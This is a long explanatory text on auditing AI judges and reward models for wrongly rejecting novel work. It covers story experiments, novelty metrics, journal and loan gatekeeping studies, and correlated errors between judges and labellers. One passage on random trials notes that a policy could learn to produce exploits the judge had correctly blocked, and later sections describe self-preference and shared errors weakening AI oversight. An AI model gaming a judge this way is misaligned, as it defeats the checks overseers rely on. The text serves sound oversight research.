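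The study used two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it from pairs of answers ranked by preference. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of practice on tasks with checkable answers. Each of the seven models served as both a writer and a judge.

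### How the surprise score works

To score a story, another language model (the reader) goes through it one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. For a story of N tokens,

surprise score = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | writing prompt and all earlier tokens).

If the three tokens in a text had probabilities of 50%, 25% and 10%, their surprises would be 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the text's score would be the average, 1.46. A higher score means a less predictable text. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of this score.

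The formula includes the writing prompt because the first few tokens of any text are hard to predict without context. When Nik Khah and Bahreini first scored stories without their prompts, short ones looked unpredictable just because they were short. A one-word story, "Silence", scored 6.2. They fixed this by showing the reader the prompt first and averaging over only the story's tokens.

Each model wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, and the other family's base model scored how unpredictable they were. Training made the writing more predictable. Zephyr's average score fell about 25% after fine-tuning, from 2.105 to 1.581. This is equivalent to perplexity falling from about eight equally likely next tokens to about five. OLMo-2's score fell by 7% to 9%.

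### Whether training changed the judges

Nik Khah and Bahreini showed each judge two stories, A and B, followed by an unfinished sentence about which was better, and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They did this instead of asking for a written verdict because base models don't reliably follow instructions. They repeated the comparison with the stories in the opposite order and averaged the results. In a second version, the unfinished sentence was about which story was more creative.

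Before any preference was measured, each judge had to choose an intact story over the same words in random order in at least 80% of 60 pairs. Without this check, a model that had only just learned to judge could appear to have acquired a bias.

Each judge then compared 200 pairs of intact stories, all written by the other family. For each judge, the team fitted

This linear model predicts the probability that the judge picks story x over story y from the differences in their surprise and log length:

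P(judge picks x) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y).

A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held fixed. If training had created that preference, b would have become more negative from the base model to the final one.

| Judge | Chose intact story when asked for "better" | Chose intact story when asked for "more creative" | b when asked for "better" |
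|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2 fine-tuned | 97% | 47% | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% | −0.069 |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% | +0.024 |
| Zephyr fine-tuned | 88% | 13% | +0.023 |
| Zephyr DPO (final) | 98% | 40% | +0.076 |

Training barely increased the judges' preference for predictable stories. The stories in an average pair read by OLMo-2's judges differed by 0.40 in surprise score, which gave the more predictable story an advantage of about 2.3 percentage points with the base judge and 2.8 with the final one, an increase of half a point. Zephyr's trained judges did not favor predictable stories on this measure. When the team scored surprise with the judge's own base model, the estimated increase was still under one point for every trained judge.

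The results can't rule out a somewhat larger change. The highest upper bound, at 95% confidence, was 2.7 points for an average pair and 4.9 points for a pair with a larger difference in surprise than 90% of the others. If two stories were equally good, a change of 4.9 points would lower the less predictable one's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 45%. That is small for one comparison, but it could matter more to a policy trained on thousands of them. The true limit may also be higher, because the calculation uses only ten prompts and the team added it after seeing the main results.

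A more basic problem is that each pair set a story from one stage of training against a story from another, and stories from later stages were usually more predictable. A judge that favored some other quality of later-stage writing could therefore appear to favor predictability, or the two preferences could cancel out. When the team added the difference in stage to the regression, some slopes changed sign. The team therefore claims only that it did not detect the expected drift.

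Training changed the judges' response to length much more. Assuming natural logarithms, a story twice as long as its rival gained about 5 points from Zephyr's base judge and 12 from its final judge. With OLMo-2, the longer story lost 5 points before training and 11 after. If good unusual stories differ in length from ordinary ones, an auditor who doesn't control for length could mistake the judges' response to length for a response to novelty.

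The result also provides little evidence about hardening, because these models went through ordinary post-training. Adv-RM labels answers far from the usual ones "rejected" and retrains the judge on them, which pushes the judge much more directly towards penalising unfamiliar text. Larger judges may also behave differently. These small ones struggled even to tell which of two stories answered the prompt, choosing correctly only 50% to 70% of the time.

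### Why "more creative" was the wrong question

Both base models could distinguish stories from scrambled text when asked which was more creative, but all five trained judges failed. Four mostly answered "A" regardless of the order of the texts, and the fifth, Zephyr's fine-tuned judge, chose the scrambled text 87% of the time.

The wording of the question caused the failure. The "better" version was ungrammatical ("The more better response is"), but the two fine-tuned judges had pass rates of 95% and 97% after it was corrected. Putting the "creative" question into each model's usual chat format didn't help. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that Zephyr's fine-tuned judge took "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text was good.

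An auditor who asked that judge about creativity might wrongly conclude that it rewarded novelty. A check with scrambled copies takes little effort and would reveal the mistake. Auditors should repeat the check for each wording and each version of the judge, since a question that works before hardening may fail afterwards.

### Why the follow-up could not hold quality fixed

To remove the confusion between predictability and training stage, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build pairs from a single writer, Zephyr's final model. Both stories would answer the same prompt and have similar length and quality, but one would be less predictable. They tried three ways of getting the less predictable story:

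- Asking the model for a response it would give less than 10% of the time. The stories were, if anything, slightly more predictable than usual.
- Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, from 1.0 to 1.3. This raised the surprise score by 0.77 on average.
- Choosing the less predictable of the stories the model wrote at its normal setting. This gave a difference of 0.18.

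The stories had to meet a minimum standard of quality before any judge read the pairs. The two researchers rated a sample from 1 to 5 for coherence, completeness and relevance to the prompt, without knowing which story was meant to be less predictable. Every story on the less predictable side had to score at least 3, and their median score had to be at least 4.

Neither method of changing predictability passed. Four sampled stories written at the higher temperature scored 2, 3, 4 and 4, while their ordinary partners all scored 5. In the worst one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. The four stories chosen for being naturally less predictable scored 4.5, 1, 2 and 4. The team stopped there without running a judge on the pairs.

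If they had continued, a judge that marked down the less predictable stories might well have been right. Suppose that 30 of 100 unusual stories are broken and the rest are as good as the predictable stories they are paired with. A judge that scores only quality rejects the 30 broken stories and picks the unusual story in half of the other 70 pairs. That is only 35 times out of 100, which looks like a strong bias against novelty even though the judge has made no mistakes. The human raters also preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs they read.

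Setting the floor in advance stops researchers from adjusting the standard to save an experiment. If the team had dropped the high-temperature story that scored 2, the remaining scores of 3, 4 and 4 would have met both conditions. The rule also stops researchers from throwing out good unusual stories because a judge's verdict on them is inconvenient.

But a floor does not make the two sides equal. Scores of 3, 4, 4 and 4 would pass even if their partners all scored 5, and a judge would be right to prefer the partners. An auditor therefore also has to match the scores within each pair.

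The failure doesn't prove that unpredictable stories are worse in general. The ordinary partners of the naturally less predictable stories scored 2, 3.5, 4 and 3, so they would have failed the same floor, which suggests that the writer was weak. The team had also chosen the widest gaps in predictability for that sample. Across all eight pairs, three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower, compared with one of the more predictable ones, but the medians were similar (4 and 3.75).

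The surprise score also failed to identify the faults. The researchers marked seven sentences that broke the logic of three stories, and only one fell in the most surprising quarter of its story. Odd but harmless phrases, such as "a deep blue river with no name", scored higher. An auditor therefore can't tell from a high average whether a story is original or broken. More capable writers, or human stories with independent quality ratings, might provide the pairs this experiment needed.

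### Other evidence that judges favour familiar text

Earlier work did find a preference for predictable text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) used conversations in which people had picked the better of two replies. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared how often people and models chose each reply. Four of the six chatbots they could test this way favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, as did the newer Llama models they added. For most of the chatbots, it made little difference whether the judge had written the reply itself.

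This is consistent with the story experiment because the two studies make different comparisons. Wataoka and colleagues compared finished judges with people, while Nik Khah and Bahreini compared trained judges with their base models. A judge could acquire a preference for familiar text in its earliest training and keep it unchanged. OLMo-2's base model already leaned toward predictable stories, and it was the only judge whose lean under "better" was clearly different from zero. A before-and-after audit would miss such a bias because both versions of the judge would share it, but comparing both versions with human verdicts would reveal it.

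Familiarity explains only part of what judges prefer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a model compare answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between the model's preference and the difference in log perplexity, which therefore accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its analysis on only the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable. Judges still favoured their own answers on a coding test, but the remaining effect on a health test was very small.

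*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) provides the closest comparison with human readers for fiction. It used 100 stories from an online writing forum and 100 from five recent models. People rated the two groups about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5 respectively, but the judge, Llama-3.3-70B, gave every model-written story a 5. People also saw no clear difference in novelty, while the judge gave the human stories 4.20 and the model-written ones 4.90.

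The judge's novelty scores also fell as perplexity rose. That's probably partly due to differences between human and model-written stories, because among the model-written ones alone, the scores rose very slightly with perplexity. The human ratings didn't support perplexity as a measure of novelty either. Less predictable stories tended to get slightly lower ratings, and the strongest correlation with any human rating was −0.23. Each story had only about 2.2 ratings, so noise would weaken even a good metric's correlation with them.

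### Language models as judges of novelty

An auditor could instead ask a language model how novel each item is. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on this by having them pick the more novel of two research ideas. One idea came from a highly rated AI conference paper that reviewers had agreed was original, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated the other in a single attempt. A computer science professor checked 30 of the pairs, including 25 that the strongest model had got wrong, and chose the human idea every time.

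Small changes in the question had very large effects. One prompt told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, while another only asked which idea was novel. Removing the mention of reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. The same change lowered accuracy by only about 7 points on pairs of human-written ideas, so a test on human work alone would have made the judge look much more consistent.

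These figures don't depend on the labels being right, because if a judge gives two different verdicts on the same pair, at least one is wrong.

Giving the judges related papers helped some and hurt others. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after seeing a paper on each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". A novelty metric with this fault would put some new combinations in the familiar group, even though keyword-pair counts are meant to detect new combinations. More reasoning made little difference overall. The six models are older than today's leading ones, but Sternlicht and colleagues also gave the newer GPT-5.6 Sol unlimited literature searches, and it still did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 did without searches.

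Models also rarely give extreme scores. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built a dataset of 1,381 research ideas with novelty scores from 1 to 5, based on conference reviews. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, ran six leading models on the test portion, and the models' scores clustered at 3 and 4. Five of the six gave no 5s to the 34 ideas that scored 5 in the dataset, although their written reasons often resembled the experts'.

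If a model groups highly novel ideas with moderately novel ones, this could hide the error an audit is meant to find. Suppose hardening raises the false rejection rate by 15 percentage points for highly novel good ideas and by 4 points for moderately novel ones. In a group of 20 highly novel and 180 moderately novel good ideas, the average rise is only 5.1 points.

Some judges make the opposite mistake and reward novelty too much. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search for biases in judges by adding features to wrong answers and checking whether judges then chose them more often. One bias it found was a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information, which hardening might correct.

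### Training against a judge that only subtracts points

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Creative Priming* that a judge can make a policy's output less varied. They trained a policy to write short hints that help another model answer creatively. The reward depended partly on the answers and partly on a judge's score for the hint.

The usual judge averaged marks for five good qualities, such as being specific to the prompt. For comparison, the team trained another policy with a judge that started at 100 and only subtracted points, 10 for a serious fault and 3 for a minor one, so a bland hint with no faults would get full marks.

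Albalak and colleagues then generated 64 answers per prompt and kept those that were at least as good as the untrained model's average and clearly different from its usual answers. The remaining answers contained an average of 16.1 distinct ideas per prompt with the usual judge and 10.4 with the penalty-only judge. Average quality hardly changed (88.2 and 88.9 out of 100), so an auditor who tracked only quality would have missed the loss. They concluded that the penalty-only judge had pushed the policy toward safe hints.

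Adding an explicit reward for departing from the usual answers almost eliminated the gap (22.8 and 21.5 distinct ideas), so some of the harm from a penalty-only judge may be avoidable.

The experiment did not measure false rejections, because the judge scored hints instead of answers and nobody counted the good hints it marked down. The penalty-only judge also gave no credit for good qualities, as the usual judge did, so the difference can't be attributed to penalties alone. Dynalize, by contrast, subtracts its penalties from a reward-model score that still favours good replies.

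### Choosing a novelty metric

The surprise score is repeatable and takes little computation, but it measures how unusual the wording is, so a confused story can score higher than a new idea told in plain sentences. Counting word sequences that don't appear in existing text has a similar weakness. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for this kind of novelty did not strike expert writers as creative. Ratings from language models matched the experts' preferences better than these counts did, so the ratings may still be useful despite their instability.

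For a small vetted set, the most direct approach is for people who haven't seen the judge's scores to rate each idea's novelty. The auditor can then use the surprise score to check whether odd wording explains the result. If the set is so large that a model has to rate novelty, the auditor should test the model on items of known novelty, choose several reasonable prompts in advance and report the results for each. A rise in false rejections that appears under only one prompt is weak evidence.

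The auditor also needs to check quality before counting variety. Albalak and colleagues' method produced 39.5 distinct ideas per prompt, and one of the methods they compared it with produced almost as many, 37.1. Among answers that passed the thresholds for quality and difference, their method had 16.1 and the other had 6.0.

To repeat the story experiment on a hardened judge, an auditor could pair human-written stories of similar quality and length, show the judge the same pairs before and after hardening, and analyse the change in its probability of picking the less predictable story. Adding prompts would help more than adding stories for the same ten prompts, because stories that share a prompt tend to have similar results. Halving the margin of error would take roughly 40 prompts.

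## Following rejected work to see what became of it

A vetted set depends on experts' opinions, and experts may share a judge's dislike of unusual work. In a follow-up study, researchers instead check how items fared after a gatekeeper rejected them. This is easiest when rejected items get another chance, as papers do when authors send them to a different journal.

### Fourteen papers that three medical journals turned away

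Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), 757 of the 946 rejected manuscripts later appeared elsewhere. The 14 most cited papers were all among the rejects, and editors had turned down 12 of them without sending them to reviewers (a desk rejection).

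Siler and colleagues put the total number of published papers at 808, but 62 and 757 add up to 819. Reports of the number of desk rejections also differ (722 or 772). Neither discrepancy matters much for what follows.

Many readers took the 14 rejections as a sign that journals are bad at recognising exceptional work. But the journals accepted only 7.6% of the papers that were eventually published (62 of 819), so they would have missed most of the top papers even by drawing lots. For a journal choosing at random, the chance of rejecting all 14 is about

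(1 − 0.076)¹⁴ ≈ 0.33,

or one in three. The count also stops at 14 because the journals accepted the 15th, as Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, points out. Random choice would pick an average of 1.1 of the top 15 papers, and the journals picked one. The desk rejections aren't surprising either. About four-fifths of all the rejections were desk rejections, so 11 of the 14 would be typical.

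The record therefore doesn't show that the journals were biased against outstanding papers, though it is some evidence that they weren't very good at spotting them. If the journals had been three times as likely to accept a top paper as an average one, the chance of their rejecting all 14 would have been only about 3%. If they had been twice as likely, it would have been 10%.

On average, the reviewers had some skill. Manuscripts with better reviews tended to get more citations, and those that editors sent to reviewers did better than desk rejects. Accepted papers might collect citations because they appeared in a famous journal, so comparisons among the rejects are more informative. Clancy reports that among 89 manuscripts that the journals reviewed and then rejected, review scores had a weak positive correlation with later citations. Card and DellaVigna, whose work Clancy also describes,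 found the same pattern among the rejects from about 30,000 submissions to four economics journals.

A gatekeeper can do better than chance across all submissions but possibly not on the very best ones. The false rejection rate for the top 14 papers was 100%, but random selection would have given 92%, and 14 papers are too few to distinguish the two rates. When a judge accepts only a small share of items, the auditor should report the false rejection rate next to that of a random judge accepting the same share.

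The false omission rate, the share of rejects that are good, can look far more reassuring. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that just 3.8% of the papers rejected by the ecology journals it studied later beat the rejecting journal's median citation count. The rate will be low whenever few submissions are outstanding, and this one may also be too low because the rejected papers often appeared in less prominent journals. However, they also received only 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journals that eventually published them.

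Good rejected papers seem to have appeared in other journals fairly quickly. In Clancy's account of the medical study, no highly cited paper took more than 500 days to appear elsewhere. A policy's rejected answers may not get a second chance, since developers often train a policy against a single judge.

### Language models reviewing papers with known outcomes

A language model can review old papers whose later success is already on record. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, tried this with nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The papers came from OpenReview, a website that publishes peer reviews, and most were submissions to AI conferences.

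For a subset of papers, the team compared review scores with several later outcomes. One was the disruption index, which runs from −1 to 1. It is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the earlier work it drew on, and low when they cite both. Another was whether a paper reached the top 1% of its field by citations. The team used the AUC to measure how well review scores predicted this. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen top paper scores higher than a randomly chosen paper outside the top 1%, so guessing gives 0.5.

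| | gpt-oss-120b | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with citations after five years | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Correlation with disruption | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| AUC for top-1% papers | 0.600 | 0.573 |

Judged by citations, this model was slightly better than the human reviewers, but it was also more likely to give disruptive papers low scores. A second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, had an AUC of only 0.526.

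The AUC comparison is weaker than it looks. According to Akella and colleagues, the subset consisted of hits that reviewers had recognised, hits they had missed, and other papers they had rated too highly. It apparently left out the ordinary papers that reviewers had correctly scored low, which puts the humans at a disadvantage. The sample may also have been small, since another test on the same subset produced usable results from gpt-oss-120b for 339 papers. With that many, each AUC would have a standard error of about 0.03, which is more than the gap between model and humans. The difference in the disruption correlations would be less than two standard errors.

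The results for novelty could mean the opposite of what they seem to, because the underlying measure gives *lower* values to more unusual combinations of references, and Akella and colleagues don't say whether they reversed it. Most models' scores had weak positive correlations with novelty (about 0.04 to 0.10), while the human scores had a negative one (−0.10). If the measure wasn't reversed, the models favoured conventional papers and the humans favoured unusual ones.

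These judges were also lenient, whereas hardening tends to make a judge strict. Their average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, and they overrated the papers humans liked least by about 4.5 to 6 points. A lenient judge can still cause false rejections if developers keep only its top-ranked items, but these results don't show what effect hardening would have.

One of the team's follow-up tests comes closer. They told two models that only 5% of papers deserve an 8 or more, and had them reason at greater length. gpt-oss-120b's average error fell from 1.88 to 1.13 points. The team didn't report whether the correlation with disruption also changed. An auditor could check this for a value judge by running the ordinary and strict versions on the same papers.

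Another drawback of using old papers as test items is that a model trained after they became famous may recognise them. The auditor could use only papers that appeared after the judge's training data ends, but would then have to wait years for citations to accumulate.

### When a rejected plan is never carried out

Most rejected plans have no later history to follow. If a city turns down a proposal for its bus network, nobody finds out how the buses would have run. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a court detains someone before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for the trial if released. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) explains that lenders likewise never see how rejected applicants would have repaid, and *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes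 the same gap for job candidates whom firms never interviewed.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that come about only after acceptance. The quality of a rejected short story is a hidden outcome, since people can still read the story and assess it. An auditor can therefore have experts review a sample of rejected stories, as the worked audit does. A rejected bus network plan is never run, so experts can only predict its results, and they may mark down a strange plan for the same reasons the judge did.

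Lenders sometimes use the outcomes of accepted applicants to estimate how rejected applicants would have turned out, a practice called reject inference. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites Crook and Banasik's finding that the necessary assumptions hold only under narrow conditions. The method works especially badly for novel plans, because the accepted plans may include nothing similar.

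Another approach uses cases where one decision-maker accepted work that another would reject. Hardening a judge creates such cases. Suppose an organisation used the original judge for a year and 300 of the plans it accepted turned out well. The auditor can show those plans to the hardened judge, with the results removed. If it rejects 45, hardening has lost the organisation 15% of the good plans that the original judge would have accepted. This test costs almost nothing, but it can't measure how many good plans both judges reject.

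Outside events occasionally lead to rejected proposals being funded, which lets researchers see what they produce. In 2009, a US stimulus law gave the National Institutes of Health $1.7 billion for research projects that the agency would not normally have funded. Clancy reports that Park, Lee and Kim compared these projects with normally funded ones, using the most cited 5% of the resulting publications. A normally funded project had a 7% chance of producing one of these publications, and a stimulus-funded project had a 4% chance. Reviewers had ranked the two groups in the right order, but they would have turned away many projects that led to prominent work. The stimulus projects were not a random sample of rejected proposals, so the 4% figure may not apply to others.

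### A lender that reconsidered rejected applicants at random

An organisation can learn how rejected items would have turned out by accepting a small random share of the items its judge rejects. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes a version of this at Stripe, a payments company that uses models to block fraudulent transactions. Some randomness in the live system lets the company evaluate its models correctly and provides unbiased data for training new ones.

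Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, ran an experiment of this kind with a South African lender whose managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. Over two months in 2004, loan officers at eight branches turned down 1,492 new applicants and marked 705 as clearly unfit for a loan, for reasons such as suspected fraud. For the other 787, who were marginal cases, a computer program randomly displayed either "approve" or "still reject". The chance of "approve" was 50% for applicants with better credit scores and 25% for the rest.

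The program picked 325 applicants. Loan officers had a financial incentive to avoid risk and approved only 53% of them, which led to 172 loans. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of these loans in full, compared with 76.4% of the loans that officers had approved in the usual way. The program's loans also appear to have been profitable, although less so than the others.

If "good" means that the borrower repays in full, most of these 172 rejections were mistakes. The share of good applicants among all 325 marginal applicants is much less certain, because officers chose which of the program's suggestions to follow. About 123 applicants received a loan and repaid it, so the share could be anywhere from 38%, if none of the 153 whom officers still refused would have repaid, to 85%, if all of them would have. An organisation that tries this with a value judge should therefore record every override or, better,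 agree in advance on grounds for a veto and apply them before the random draw.

The experiment provides no information about the 705 applicants whom officers had excluded. Excluding them was a sensible precaution for a lender, but a similar rule in an audit of a value judge might remove the items that matter most, since a judge biased against novelty may give the most novel plans its lowest scores.

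### Weighting the results

Trials are expensive, so an auditor may want to give some rejected items a higher chance of acceptance than others. This is fine as long as every item has some chance, and the auditor knows that chance and weights each result by one divided by it. A success with a 5% chance of acceptance counts as 20, because it stands for about 20 similar items, most of which nobody tried.

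In an invented example, a judge rejects 1,000 small plans for running a community centre:

| Judge's score | Plans rejected | Chance of a trial | Trials | Successes | Weight | Estimated good plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 200 | 25% | 50 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Far below it | 800 | 5% | 40 | 4 | 20 | 80 |

Of the 90 trials, 24 succeeded, an unweighted rate of 27%. The weighted estimate is 160 good plans among 1,000 rejects, a false omission rate of 16%. Half of those estimated good plans are in the group with very low scores, where only four trials succeeded.

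The organisation also knows how its accepted plans turned out. If 340 of them succeeded, there were about 500 good plans and the judge rejected 160, a false rejection rate of 32%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 19% to 41%, mainly because each of the four successes in the lower group represents 20 plans. To audit novelty, the organisation's auditor could use a novelty metric that doesn't depend on the judge, give unusual plans a higher chance of selection, and calculate their false rejection rate separately.

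### When random acceptance is unacceptable

Random acceptance suits plans that are easy to try and reverse, such as a new layout for a newsletter or a different format for a weekly meeting. It is a bad idea if failure could seriously hurt someone. A counselling service should not send a distressed patient a reply that its judge rejected to see what happens.

Trialing a random sample of rejected items is more dangerous when the judge has been hardened, because some of the rejected items will be exploits that the judge learned to catch, and the sample will include a few of them. People should screen the sample for serious harm before any trial and report how many items they remove, so that readers can see how much of the rejected pile remains unmeasured.

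The policy should also get no reward for an item that passed only because of the draw. Otherwise, training could teach it to produce more of the exploits that the judge had correctly rejected. The organisation can carry out the plan and record the result for the audit without changing the training reward the judge set.

The need for consent is another limit. Karlan and Zinman's applicants did not know that chance had played a part in the decision, and the standard loan charged interest at 200% a year. Many ethics committees would question that closely today. People affected by a trial of a rejected plan should know that the plan was rejected and is being tested, and they should be able to decline.

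### Why later success differs from approval on reflection

An outcome recorded later is only a substitute for what people would approve of on reflection. Citations measure attention from other researchers, who may cite a paper because it describes a convenient method. In *Peer review and gatekeeping* (Bloom, 2014), an editor at the BMJ, one of the three medical journals, says its research editors look for work that could affect clinical practice and interest a broad range of readers, and don't aim to pick papers that will be highly cited. By that standard, some of the 14 rejections may have been correct.

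A rejected paper's later success also depends on who wrote it and what they do after the rejection. A study presented at the Peer Review Congress found that authors from Western countries were 6.7% more likely than others to publish their rejected papers elsewhere, even though the papers had seemed similar in quality when they were rejected. Only 59.3% of the rejected papers were eventually published. A count of later successes therefore misses good papers whose authors gave up, and it may include weak papers that succeeded because their authors rewrote them after the rejection.

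Akella and colleagues note that disruptive work can take longer to gain recognition, so a citation count after five years may favour papers that extend a busy field. An auditor who relies on that count could mark a rejection as correct when the idea was good but slow to be recognised.

Popularity is an especially poor standard for checking a hardened judge's rejections. Suppose a judge used to overrate flattering advice and developers retrained it to stop. If the auditor treats widely shared advice as good, they will wrongly count a false rejection whenever the judge turns down flattery that readers enjoyed and shared, even though hardening was meant to make the judge do this.

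The loan experiment comes closer to answering the right question because Karlan and Zinman also surveyed applicants' households 6 to 12 months later, collecting information that repayment records don't contain. Applicants whom the program had picked were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those it hadn't, and their households were less likely to have gone hungry. The picked applicants also reported about 8% more stress, although chance could explain that difference.

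Even so, the survey didn't include a question about whether borrowers were glad, in hindsight, to have received the loan. An auditor who runs a trial can ask the people it affected that question once they have lived with the result for a while.

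## How an audit can share the judge's biases

An auditor without outcome data has to rely on opinions. If those opinions are wrong about the same items as the judge, the audit will count the judge's mistaken rejections as correct.

### How shared errors hide false rejections

Medical researchers face this problem when they check a new test against an older, imperfect one. In a constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the new test detects 80% of infections, while the older one detects 50% and never gives a false alarm. If the two tests miss infections independently, checking the new test against the older one gives the correct figure of 80%. If they tend to miss the same infections, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%.

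Now replace the infections with good outcomes, the new test with the judge and the older test with the auditor's labels. The judge's true false rejection rate is 20%, but the audit reports 4%. As long as the labeller never calls a bad outcome good,

measured rate = F − ρ√(F(1 − F)(1 − s)/s),

where F is the true false rejection rate, s is the share of good outcomes that the labeller recognises, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors and the labeller's on good outcomes. When ρ is zero, the second term disappears. A labeller who overlooks half of the good outcomes can therefore still give the right rate, provided they aren't disproportionately the ones the judge rejects.

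If the labeller and the judge share errors, hardening can make the judge worse without changing the audit's result. Suppose a labeller recognises only 100 of 200 good plans. The original judge rejects 10 of the recognised plans and 30 of the unrecognised ones, while the hardened judge rejects 10 and 60. The actual false rejection rate rises from 20% to 35%, but the measured rate stays at 10% because the audit counts only the plans the labeller recognised as good.

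Statistics alone probably can't correct for biases the audit shares with the judge. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, several methods of correcting for an imperfect reference all performed poorly when the test and the reference tended to err together.

### Where the overlap comes from

An auditor who uses a model to label the test items may copy the judge's errors into the labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Correct answers were marked wrong whenever the first model had got the question wrong, so models more accurate than it scored too low. If a labeller from the judge's family makes the judge's mistakes on a vetted set, good outcomes that the judge fails to recognise are left out of the count, and the measured false rejection rate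 falls. REFORM's model-checked labels carry the same risk.

Human labels can have this fault too, if the labellers also supplied the judge's training data. Suppose the psychologists whose preferences shaped Baldo and colleagues' counselling judge dislike a new kind of reply that patients would, on reflection, welcome. The judge learns to score such replies low, and if an auditor asks the same psychologists to vet them, they label them bad. The measured false rejection rate falls again, and the judge's apparent accuracy rises because its scores match the labels.

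The choice of candidates affects which good outcomes the rate covers. If the candidates come from a model related to the judge, most of them may be answers the judge tends to favor. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of open models and found that each gave its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from the other families gave the same answers.

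The answers had to be held fixed because their quality differed between families. Qwen's answers were stronger and Yi's weaker, so when Awuni and colleagues instead compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, the Qwen judge seemed to have a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge none. With the answers held fixed, the bias was 7.6 points for both.

Shared training data can create a similar bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on data from a model related to the judge, and that this bias was especially hard to detect on subjective questions. Candidates from an unrelated model may not add much variety, since Jiang and colleagues report that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of that similarity to the shared prompt, though some remained after they accounted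 for it.

Finally, a novelty metric computed from the text can partly measure how familiar the text is to the judge. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges assigned each token of their own family's answers about twice the probability, on average, that they assigned each token of other families' answers. A surprise score from a model in the judge's family could therefore count an answer as novel just because a model from another family wrote it.

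If a novelty metric misclassifies plans, it distorts the comparison between novel and familiar outcomes. Suppose a judge rejects 40% of 100 novel good plans and 10% of 100 familiar good plans, and the metric misclassifies 30 plans from each group. If those plans are typical of their true groups, the measured rejection rates are 31% and 19%, and the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 12. The metric can also exaggerate the gap if the judge tends to reject oddly worded plans and the metric counts odd wording as novelty.

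### How often language models err together

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. To measure the similarity that remains, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the average probability, across all multiple-choice questions, that two models choose the same option when each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected between two unrelated models of the same accuracy. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.42.

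Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflected the accuracy of the models being judged, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for it. One Qwen judge passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. Across 130 models, more capable models also made more similar mistakes.

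Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models only on questions that both had got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. That baseline is easy to exceed because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would cluster on them too. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

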